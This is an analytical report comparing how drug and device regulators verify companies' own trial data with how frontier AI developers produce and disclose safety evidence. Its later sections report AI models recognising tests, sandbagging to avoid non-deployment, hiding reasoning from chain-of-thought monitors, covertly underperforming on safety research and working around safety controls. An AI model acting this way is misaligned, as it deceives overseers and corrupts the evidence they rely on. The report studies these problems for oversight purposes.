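Another null result comes from a much narrower field. Rufato, Prado and colleagues (2026), in *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain*, studied 430 trials of pain relief after the removal of wisdom teeth. They found no significant association between sponsorship and positive results, and concluded that sponsored and unsponsored trials give comparably reliable evidence.

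Their data don't support such a firm conclusion. Results were positive in 111 of 127 sponsored trials (87%) and 76 of 98 unsponsored ones (78%). Their statistical test also included 202 trials with unclear or unreported funding, which diluted this difference. Comparing only the sponsored and unsponsored trials gives a p-value of almost exactly 5%, the usual threshold for significance. Even a significant difference would not demonstrate bias, because the sponsored trials were much larger and more often used a placebo, and both make a positive result more likely.

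Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, objects more generally that nobody has identified a clear mechanism by which company money distorts results, and that researchers should not treat industry influence as a separate kind of bias. He has a point about classification. If companies' trials look better because those with unfavorable results go unpublished, that is publication bias, which independent researchers can also introduce. But the antidepressant studies do identify non-publication as a mechanism, and Oostrom found it to be much stronger for sponsored drugs. A regulator can reasonably use company funding as a reason to look for missing trials.

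### Are safety findings biased too?

Nearly all this evidence concerns whether drugs work, and researchers know much less about bias in reports of harm. Cochrane found only four papers that compared safety results. Company-funded studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable safety results, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true effect could be large or even in the opposite direction. Cochrane rated this evidence as very low quality. The previous version of its review had concluded that company-funded studies did report more favourable findings on harm, as *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* (Seehusen and Koren, 2013) explains.

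Oostrom did not study side effects, and both comparisons of journals with FDA files measured only efficacy. Turner and colleagues mention that, in separate work, they found that journal articles on the older antidepressants often reported serious adverse events incompletely or in ways that conflicted with the FDA's information. That suggests selective reporting also affects safety results, but it doesn't show by how much.

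Safety results may be easier to slant than efficacy results, because a company can report no significant harm from a trial too small or too short to detect one, whereas showing that a drug works requires a trial sensitive enough to detect the benefit. The average treatment group in Oostrom's data had 100 patients, and the average trial lasted nine weeks. If a side effect occurred in one patient in 100 during that time, more than a third of such groups would have no cases of it.

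## How do drug and device regulators check a company's own data?

The FDA lets drug companies run their own trials, but it can check their evidence at every stage, from the trial plan to reports of side effects after the drug goes on sale. In August 2024 it rejected MDMA (ecstasy) as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), even though both of the company's final-stage trials had succeeded. The case illustrates most of the FDA's safeguards, as well as a weakness that the FDA noticed before the trials began and allowed to remain.

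### The plan for the MDMA trials

The applicant was Lykos Therapeutics, a company created by the psychedelic research nonprofit MAPS. Patients took either MDMA or a placebo in three day-long sessions, and both groups received psychotherapy. According to an FDA briefing document (2024), the agency warned at a 2016 meeting that patients could probably tell MDMA from an inactive placebo. It suggested comparing the full dose with a low dose of MDMA or with niacin, a vitamin whose physical effects patients can feel. The company objected that low doses had made a few earlier participants more anxious and that niacin could worsen PTSD symptoms.

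In 2017 the company requested a special protocol assessment, in which the FDA reviews a trial's plan and says whether its design could support approval. The FDA rejected the first version but agreed to the inactive placebo, despite "concerns regarding the adequacy of the blind". It accepted a revised plan in July.

The plan set the trials' primary endpoint, or main measure of success, as the change in a PTSD severity score after 18 weeks. Interviewers scored the patients by video without knowing which treatment each patient had received.

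On the 80-point scale, patients on MDMA improved 11.9 points more than those on placebo in the first trial and 8.9 points more in the second. But in a survey that the FDA had suggested, about 90% of patients on MDMA and 75% of those on placebo correctly guessed what they had taken. Hope or disappointment may have affected how they described their symptoms, and an interviewer who doesn't know which treatment they received can't correct for that. The company argued that such an effect was very unlikely to explain the benefit, according to Clinical Trials Arena. The FDA's reviewers thought it had probably affected the results but could not measure by how much.

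### What reanalysis and inspections found

Drug companies give the FDA electronic records for each patient, which its statisticians can use to rerun the analysis. In the MDMA trials, the statisticians noticed that the company had departed from its plan on a technical step and found that this made no practical difference.

The FDA's reviewers were more critical of a follow-up study meant to show that the benefit lasted. The company had pooled patients from both trials. The FDA analysed the two groups separately, because patients from the first trial had already learned which treatment they had received. About a quarter of the original patients did not take part, and 20 of those who did reported using illicit MDMA in the meantime. The reviewers concluded that the study was not properly designed to show how long the benefit lasted.

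Reanalysis can't recover information that nobody recorded. The FDA had told Lykos to record effects related to potential abuse, which can include euphoria, and the written plan for the second trial defined adverse events broadly enough to cover them. However, FDA inspectors found training slides in which the company told staff to leave out "positive or favorable effects", according to Psychedelic Alpha's *Unpacking FDA’s MDMA Rejection Letter and the Road Ahead for Lykos*. Reviewers could see from the data that these effects were missing, but the FDA found the instruction to omit them only by inspecting.

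Inspectors also found several unreported adverse events at two or more trial sites. People who said they knew about the events told Psychedelic Alpha that the events were trivial. The Microdose's *FDA makes public its letter to Lykos* reports that the FDA asked for a new trial and suggested an independent audit of all the study records, including recordings of the treatment sessions.

The company's founder, Rick Doblin, accused the FDA of changing its requirements midway, according to BioSpace's *With Lykos MDMA Rejection Letter Out*. He has a point about the patients who had used MDMA before. The FDA's rejection letter objected that they were more likely to recognise the drug's effects, but the company says it told the FDA before the final-stage trials that about 30% of its earlier participants had used it, the magazine Reason reports. His complaint is weaker on adverse events, because the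 FDA had given clear instructions in 2017. The FDA also never guaranteed approval when it accepted the trial plan.

### What each safeguard blocks

| Safeguard | What it helps to block | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the plan before the trial | Poor design, and changes made after seeing results | Advice that the company declines, or staff who don't follow the plan |
| Agreed endpoint | Choosing the most flattering outcome afterwards | An outcome that matters little to patients |
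| Blinding | Bias from the expectations of patients and staff | Drugs with obvious effects |
| Preregistration | Hiding a whole trial or quietly changing its goal | Vague entries and results that the company never posts |
| Patient-level data and reanalysis | Slanted analysis and unjustified exclusion of patients | Events that staff did not record |
| Site inspections | Invented, altered or missing records | Problems at sites that nobody inspects |
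| Penalties | Deliberate falsification | Honest bias and undetected fraud |
| Duties after approval | Overlooking harms too rare or slow to appear in trials | Harm to patients before anyone notices it |

No safeguard in the table makes a company choose the most informative comparator, and a drug can often win approval by beating a placebo. Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues (2024) note in *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials* that companies often have little incentive to test against an available medicine. The FDA can refuse approval over a poor comparator, but only after the company has run the trial.

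The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected only about 1% of trial sites over the previous several years. If one of a trial's 50 sites had invented data and the FDA inspected three at random, it would have a 6% chance of visiting that site. In practice, the agency improves its odds by targeting sites with many patients or unusual results.

Doctors may also never learn what inspectors find. Charles Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, identified 57 published trials in which FDA inspectors had found serious problems at a site, including false information in 22 trials. Only three of the 78 resulting journal articles mentioned any of the problems.

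Penalties for false data can be large. The generic drug maker Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in the United States in 2013 and agreed to pay $500 million over manufacturing violations and false statements to the FDA. The FDA can also bar people convicted of certain offences from working on drug applications.

After approval, a company must report serious side effects, and the FDA can order further studies. If the FDA had approved MDMA, it would probably have required liver tests, which the final-stage trials had not included. These requirements let patients get a drug sooner, but the first patients take it before anyone has answered the remaining safety questions.

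### Study 329

The FDA's checks can work well and still fail to protect patients if doctors rely on a misleading journal article. Between 1994 and 1998, the company that is now GlaxoSmithKline tested the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, on adolescents with depression. The 2001 article on this trial, known as Study 329, called the drug "generally well tolerated and effective".

GSK's marketing described a trial of paroxetine for adolescent depression as showing "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". In 2002, an FDA reviewer called it a "failed trial", because neither paroxetine nor an older antidepressant had done significantly better than the placebo. The FDA never approved paroxetine for adolescent depression. But doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other uses, and in 2002 they wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for American children and adolescents, according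 to figures from New York's attorney general cited in *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015).

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the data on the trial's 275 patients, using the outcomes the company had originally specified. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the planned measures showed a significant benefit. Patients on paroxetine had more serious harms, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

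A co-author explained in InSight+ (2015) that the company's internal study report listed more side effects than the journal article, but still omitted many that the researchers found in individual patients' forms. A regulator that read only the company's report would have missed them.

Some of the researchers had conflicts of interest of their own. One had testified for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and another had done paid work for a law firm in a case about Study 329. But the researchers filed their analysis plan with GSK in advance and published detailed data and their code, so critics can check whether their choices affected the result.

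In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil allegations, including that it had helped publish a misleading article on paroxetine. The article has not been retracted. The journal attached a warning to it in 2025 and began a review, and in March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit that sought to force a retraction (Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026)).

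### Patient-level data in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has relied on companies' own analyses more than the FDA has. Companies usually send it summaries, or patient records as PDF listings, which it says can make analysis harder and slow its reviews (EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*). The law already lets the EMA ask for the raw data at any time, according to Citeline's *EMA To See If Reviewing Patient-Level Data Can Speed Up Drug Evaluations*.

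In 2022 the EMA launched a pilot in which companies could volunteer patient-level data in a format that regulators can analyse. It planned to cover about ten regulatory procedures over two to three years (EMA's *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025)), but later extended the pilot until further notice. In a survey of participants, 83% saw added value in having the data from the start (EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*). The EMA has since called the pilot successful and has been preparing for possible wider use.

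The survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show how often the data would change a decision. The pilot is also a weak test of whether reviewing raw data exposes misleading evidence, because a company that expects awkward questions can decline to take part. Regulators would see such companies' data only if they were required to submit it.

### What p-values show about preregistration

Researchers can look for the effect of preregistration in the p-values of the results that companies file. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the drug made no difference. With honest reporting, the number of results should change smoothly as p-values cross 5%, the usual threshold for significance. A sudden jump just below 5% suggests that some researchers hid near misses or tried different analyses until one gave a significant result, a practice called p-hacking.

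*P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) examined 12,621 p-values from ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry. It found no sign of widespread manipulation, but it did find a jump at the 5% threshold in final-stage trials by companies outside the ten largest.

Companies also reported significant results more often in final-stage trials (71%) than in mid-stage ones (46%), while other sponsors had a rate of about 35% at both stages. The rise could have a legitimate explanation, since a company saves money and spares patients by dropping drugs that do badly in mid-stage trials. Adda and colleagues matched trials of the same drug for the same condition to estimate this effect. They found that dropping these drugs explained nearly all of the rise for the ten largest companies, but left 18 percentage points of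 a 26-point rise unexplained for smaller ones. One possible reason is that small companies have less reputation to lose if someone catches them.

Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, compared 3,604 trials registered by their start date with 1,206 registered later. Among the late registrations, results for the main outcomes were 54% more common just inside the threshold for statistical significance than just outside it. The preregistered trials showed no statistically significant jump at the threshold. Neither group showed one for secondary outcomes, where companies have less to gain from a good result.

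More honest researchers may be more likely to register early. To reduce this bias, Decker and Ottaviani compared trials by the same sponsor and looked only at results with p-values between roughly 3% and 8%. Within that range, preregistered trials were still 10 to 12 percentage points less likely to have a significant result. This estimate is imprecise and shrinks when the comparison includes results further from the significance threshold, so it supports preregistration but doesn't prove that preregistration caused the difference.

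These tests also miss some kinds of bias, such as a weak comparator, which makes a drug look better without creating a jump at 5%. Only 43.5% of the relevant trials had posted results, though the law did not require all of them to. In a sample from three leading medical journals, Hughes and colleagues found that 78% of industry-funded trials had posted results, compared with 41% of the rest.

The registry's rules are fairly loose. US law allows registration up to 21 days after a trial starts and doesn't require a full analysis plan. Sponsors can edit their entries, though the registry keeps the old versions. Sponsors that fail to report results can be fined more than $10,000 a day, but by April 2023 the FDA had issued only four notices of non-compliance and collected no fines.

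### AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA treats software that helps diagnose or treat patients as a medical device, so the makers of many AI products already submit their own test data to a regulator. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in 2025. Most analyse medical images, for example by marking a possible tumour on a scan.

Devices reach the American market by three main routes. Makers of high-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical evidence. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the "De Novo" route. But well over 90% of AI devices have used a third route, called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The maker can often do this without a clinical trial.

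AI developers often test diagnostic software retrospectively, by running it on stored scans from patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. This is quick and cheap, but the developer may choose scans that are clearer or more typical than those in a busy hospital. This kind of test also doesn't show how doctors will respond to the software's advice. A prospective study collects new cases after the test is planned, which makes it harder to pick convenient ones.

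Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated*, examined FDA summaries for 130 AI devices. Of these, 126 had only retrospective testing, and the summaries for 93 reported no testing at more than one site. Testing at several sites matters because software can learn features of a particular hospital's equipment or patients. Wu and colleagues trained models on one hospital's X-rays to detect collapsed lungs, and the models did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

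A later review, *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024), found more prospective testing. It found published prospective testing for 148 of 521 devices (28%), but a randomised trial for only 22. It found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%). The FDA may have seen confidential evidence for some of these, but a hospital deciding whether to buy one could not check it.

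In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) linked 950 devices to recall records. Sixty of the devices had 182 recalls between them, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation, but the devices also differed in age, use and manufacturer, so this doesn't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Still, the number of early recalls suggests that some faults could have been found before release.

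Software also changes after its maker has tested it. The FDA now lets a maker submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future updates and how the maker will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. As with preregistration, the maker commits to its tests in advance, but it still runs them itself, and the FDA may not see the results before an update reaches patients.

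### Delay, expense and industry fees

Checking evidence thoroughly can keep a useful treatment from patients. MAPS (2025) objected that the MDMA decision delayed a potentially life-saving treatment for 13 million Americans with PTSD, and the company said another trial would take several years. This delay harms patients if the drug works as well as the trials suggested. But the delay might have been shorter if the FDA had refused in 2017 to accept a comparator it already doubted, or if the company had recorded adverse events as instructed.

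Hughes and colleagues cite average costs of $12 million to $53 million for final-stage trials in the United States, depending on the disease. Large companies can afford that more easily than universities or small firms. Stricter reporting rules may also discourage some trials, and Adda and colleagues want researchers to measure this effect before governments tighten the rules. Decker and Ottaviani warn that rigid plans could stop scientists from following up on unexpected findings.

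Regulators also depend on the companies they check for much of their income. A drug company pays the FDA more than $4 million to review an application with clinical data. Industry fees cover about two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's drug programme and roughly nine-tenths of the EMA's budget. The company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency doesn't earn more from an application by approving it.

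The FDA's drug fees, however, come with targets for how quickly it reviews applications. The agency negotiates these targets with industry before Congress renews the fees every five years. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. Reviewers may have rushed these decisions, though harder cases may also take longer to decide.

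## What safety evidence do frontier AI developers produce, and how good is it?

Frontier AI developers publish their safety evidence in two kinds of document. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. A system card comes out with a new model and describes the model's tests and safeguards. California and the EU now require large developers to document much of this, but developers still choose most of the tests and thresholds, run most of the tests and draw the conclusions themselves. By contrast, the FDA reviews a company's evidence for a new drug, and can reanalyse the data, before the company can sell it.

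### How a framework leads to a release

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows the usual steps, which start with identifying a threat. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development.

OpenAI sets capability thresholds for each area of risk, which describe what a model must be able to do for the threat to be serious. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

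On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It ran more tests and announced on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

A developer must add safeguards when its model crosses a threshold. OpenAI encrypted Astra's files, isolated the systems it ran on, and set up monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the model. It also limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

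The company then judges how much risk remains with the safeguards in place. Staff write reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. An internal advisory group assesses the reports and advises the company's leaders (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025), who approve or refuse the release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

A developer can therefore release a model that has crossed a capability threshold. Astra crossed the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework and was publicly available two days after the announcement. The release depended on OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were good enough, so a regulator needs evidence about the safeguards at least as much as about the model.

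### Who decides, and who else reviews the decision

Three leading American developers each keep the final decision inside the company. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's framework, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Developer | Who decides | When the framework requires outside review |
|---|---|---|
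| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | When a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public risk report omits important information, or when the Trust asks for a review |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | When OpenAI thinks a release needs deeper testing and outside testing is available and feasible |
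| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | Never as a fixed condition of release |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect members of Anthropic's board, must approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish anything that isn't confidential. These are good rules, but they rarely have to apply. Anthropic judged that its September 2026 model did not cross the threshold for automated research, so outside review was not automatically required, though METR tested the model anyway.

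Even a compulsory review could come too late to affect a release. Anthropic sends its risk report to the board after the chief executive has approved it, and to reviewers within a week of that. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment.

Anthropic also controls the threshold that triggers the review. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, arguing that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. That is a reasonable point about runaway progress, but under this rule a model could do a great deal of AI research without triggering a review.

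### The change to Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic used to make a stronger promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the original policy, the company would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

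In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitment. It now promises, under either of two conditions, to delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. The first is that Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is that it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, but Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

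Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. The careful developer would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

The argument has some force, but the change makes the promise harder to enforce. Outsiders could try to check the old commitment by comparing a model's capabilities with its safeguards, whereas the new one depends on what Anthropic believes about its rivals' unreleased models. OpenAI has allowed itself a similar exception since 2025, when it said it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a comparable one (Fortune (2025)).

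Developers still pause training voluntarily. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week halt to one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. One of its unreleased models had earlier breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic issued five versions of its own framework between February and July 2026. Some revisions are sensible as the technology changes, but when a developer reports that a model met its rules, a regulator has to check whether the developer had changed them.

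### One claim, from test to conclusion

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both reported that the model did not cross a threshold called CB-2, a judgement Anthropic held "with some uncertainty". A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

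Much of the evidence came from red teaming, in which specialists tried to plan attacks with the model's help and then rated its usefulness from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's.

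A regulator would have to accept that so few experts were enough. If one in five qualified experts would have given the model a 4, a panel of three would still include none of them about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

The regulator must also accept that the testers succeeded at elicitation, meaning that they drew out the model's full ability. The red teams generally used an earlier version without safeguards, because a normal version would refuse to help. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed, though Anthropic thinks this made no significant difference. It also says some weaknesses it found, such as overconfident plans and a lack of new ideas, may have been worse in the version it tested than in the finished model. If so, the red teaming understated what the finished model could do.

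Anthropic's human comparisons are also imperfect. In one exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

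Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercise agreed that generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That result is some evidence that the model had reached the threshold. However, the specialists may not have been world leaders, and because every team had the model's help, the exercise did not directly measure how much the model added. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.

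Another comparison used 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning and biology. They designed RNA sequences and were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use and an allowance of one million tokens (pieces of text). A regulator relying on this comparison would have to assume that a larger allowance would not have raised the model's score much, and that performance on such a short task is useful evidence about a weapons programme lasting months or years.

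Anthropic also chooses the threshold. In March 2025 it set one for models that could "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The present one requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. A model could help a programme a great deal without replacing its best scientist. Anthropic last revised the threshold on 26 May 2026 and said the change was meant to match the threat more closely. Two weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for its previous model, Mythos 5, it judged that the model fell below the threshold. This doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to get the result it wanted, but a regulator could check by asking for the verdict under both wordings.

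Finally, Anthropic concluded from the test results that the model could not replace rare talent, because it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. But the well-resourced team described in the threshold would have scientists with recent PhDs, who might catch many of those mistakes.

Anthropic's conclusion is still plausible, and an error might matter less than it first appears because the company applied expanded biology safeguards to the model anyway. Those safeguards are most of what its policy plans for a model above the threshold. The regulator more urgently needs to know whether they would stop a determined team.

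### Audits of system cards and frameworks

Most of the evidence in system cards comes from the developers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), traced the evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal and about 166 came from outside evaluators, with the same evaluators appearing in several developers' cards. Developers fund some of these evaluators, and the rest of the money comes mainly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

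The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. It also records who ran the tests rather than how good they were, and an internal test can be better than an outside one. But its count gives regulators reason to ask who paid for any test described as independent.

Readers often can't judge a test's quality from a model card. STREAM is a checklist of what a report on chemical and biological tests should contain, such as the number of questions, the scoring method and the performance of human experts. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly for their relatively detailed documentation.

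Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, fully described how the testers had elicited the model's abilities, or specified what result would have proved the conclusion wrong. The last omission is especially serious, because a developer that hasn't said what result would change its conclusion can explain away almost any score. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have followed it.

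Reed and colleagues also show how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later ran their recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and came close on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved, but not that it rivalled experts.

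Anthropic's 2026 card gives much more of this detail, including the scoring scales and the scores Anthropic treats as notable. It also shows that results are still sensitive to how a test is run. When Anthropic updated how it ran the virology test, Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful. Both models were far above the human experts' average of 0.22, so the change mattered little here, but a similar change could matter for a model close to a threshold.

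*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria based on risk management in older safety-critical industries. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Companies generally set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no capability level at which they would pause development. These ratings predate the 2026 changes to Anthropic's policy.

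The evidence is thinner still for many open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded. Nearly all had some documentation, but only 75% had any information about safety. Often this was only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of any testing. More popular models were not better documented, so user demand doesn't seem to be pushing developers to disclose more.

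### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, unlike a drug, whose chemistry is the same inside and outside a trial. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to make cars behave differently during emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to do this in training without anyone intending it.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell if each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better. Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. Anthropic found in 2025 that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test made it misbehave more often in some tests.

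If a model can recognise when it is being tested, a regulator could have much less reason to be confident in its test results. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* gives an example in which a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model would misbehave on 1% of tasks. If the model passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned model would recognise every test and behave well, passing provides no evidence and the chance stays at 50%. If it would recognise nine tests in ten, only the other 100 provide evidence, and the chance falls to about 27%.

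A model could also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In one case the paper reproduces, Claude 3.7 read that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. It planned some wrong answers, then reasoned that the exercise might be testing its ethics and answered correctly.

Developers look for such reasoning in the chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model reasons there about how it will be graded or monitored. This measure misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words. OpenAI also found that Astra controlled its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information. Astra could underperform and avoid detection when testers told it to. Anthropic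 likewise found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing hidden side tasks. Anthropic called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

These findings make some reassuring results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, as OpenAI's other tests suggest. But if the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, they could also have missed more of the misbehaviour, which would explain some of the drop. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting.

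### Models that help produce the evidence

AI models also do some of the safety work. OpenAI uses them to attack new models in search of weaknesses and to investigate suspicious behaviour, and developers use them to grade answers in many tests. This allows far more testing than people could do alone, but the quality of the evidence then depends on how well the models do the work.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some work when that work was presented as safety research, and that the model did not disclose this. It completed about 10% of the graded items, compared with about 16% when the work was presented as capabilities research.

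Poor work of this kind would tend to make a product look safer. A model that attacks another model with little effort finds fewer weaknesses, and a test that a model builds poorly may miss a dangerous ability. Careless staff can weaken a drug trial too, but the drug itself doesn't help run the trial. OpenAI's finding gives regulators reason to ask which parts of the evidence a model produced and how people checked them, for example by planting known faults to see whether the model reported them. The finding doesn't show that any published safety result was wrong.

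Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. But this is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not commit to following alone.

### The developers' case

Developers can fairly reply that they publish many unflattering results. In its September card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. It was also more likely to follow instructions to lie. An external tester had seen it exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. OpenAI disclosed that Astra had become harder to monitor, and later corrected results from health evaluations it had run with the wrong settings.

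Developers test their models more than any outsider does. They can examine unreleased versions, remove the safeguards and study how their own staff use a model at work. Anthropic's internal monitoring found that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety controls, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. An outside group with a few weeks of ordinary access would probably never see behaviour that rare. Monitoring is also expensive, and OpenAI estimates that its own adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

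This candour is a good reason to doubt that the companies are simply hiding bad news. It is weaker evidence that they have disclosed everything important, because an awkward finding does a developer little harm if the release goes ahead anyway. OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical is stronger evidence, since the company paused work, tightened security and held back some features as a result. Even that rating had some commercial value, because customers learned from it that the model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws.

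## What must AI developers submit by law, and what may authorities check?

No statute in the European Union or the United States requires AI developers to get a regulator's approval of their safety evidence before releasing a general-purpose model. Developers must file or publish evidence, most of which they produce themselves. The European Commission can then test the model. California and New York have given no agency a comparable power, and the US government tests models under arrangements it describes as voluntary.

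| Regime | What the developer submits | When | Who may verify it | What a false statement can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | A declaration of compliance, with a technical file that authorities can ask for | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | National authorities, and for some systems an outside body before sale | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading an authority |
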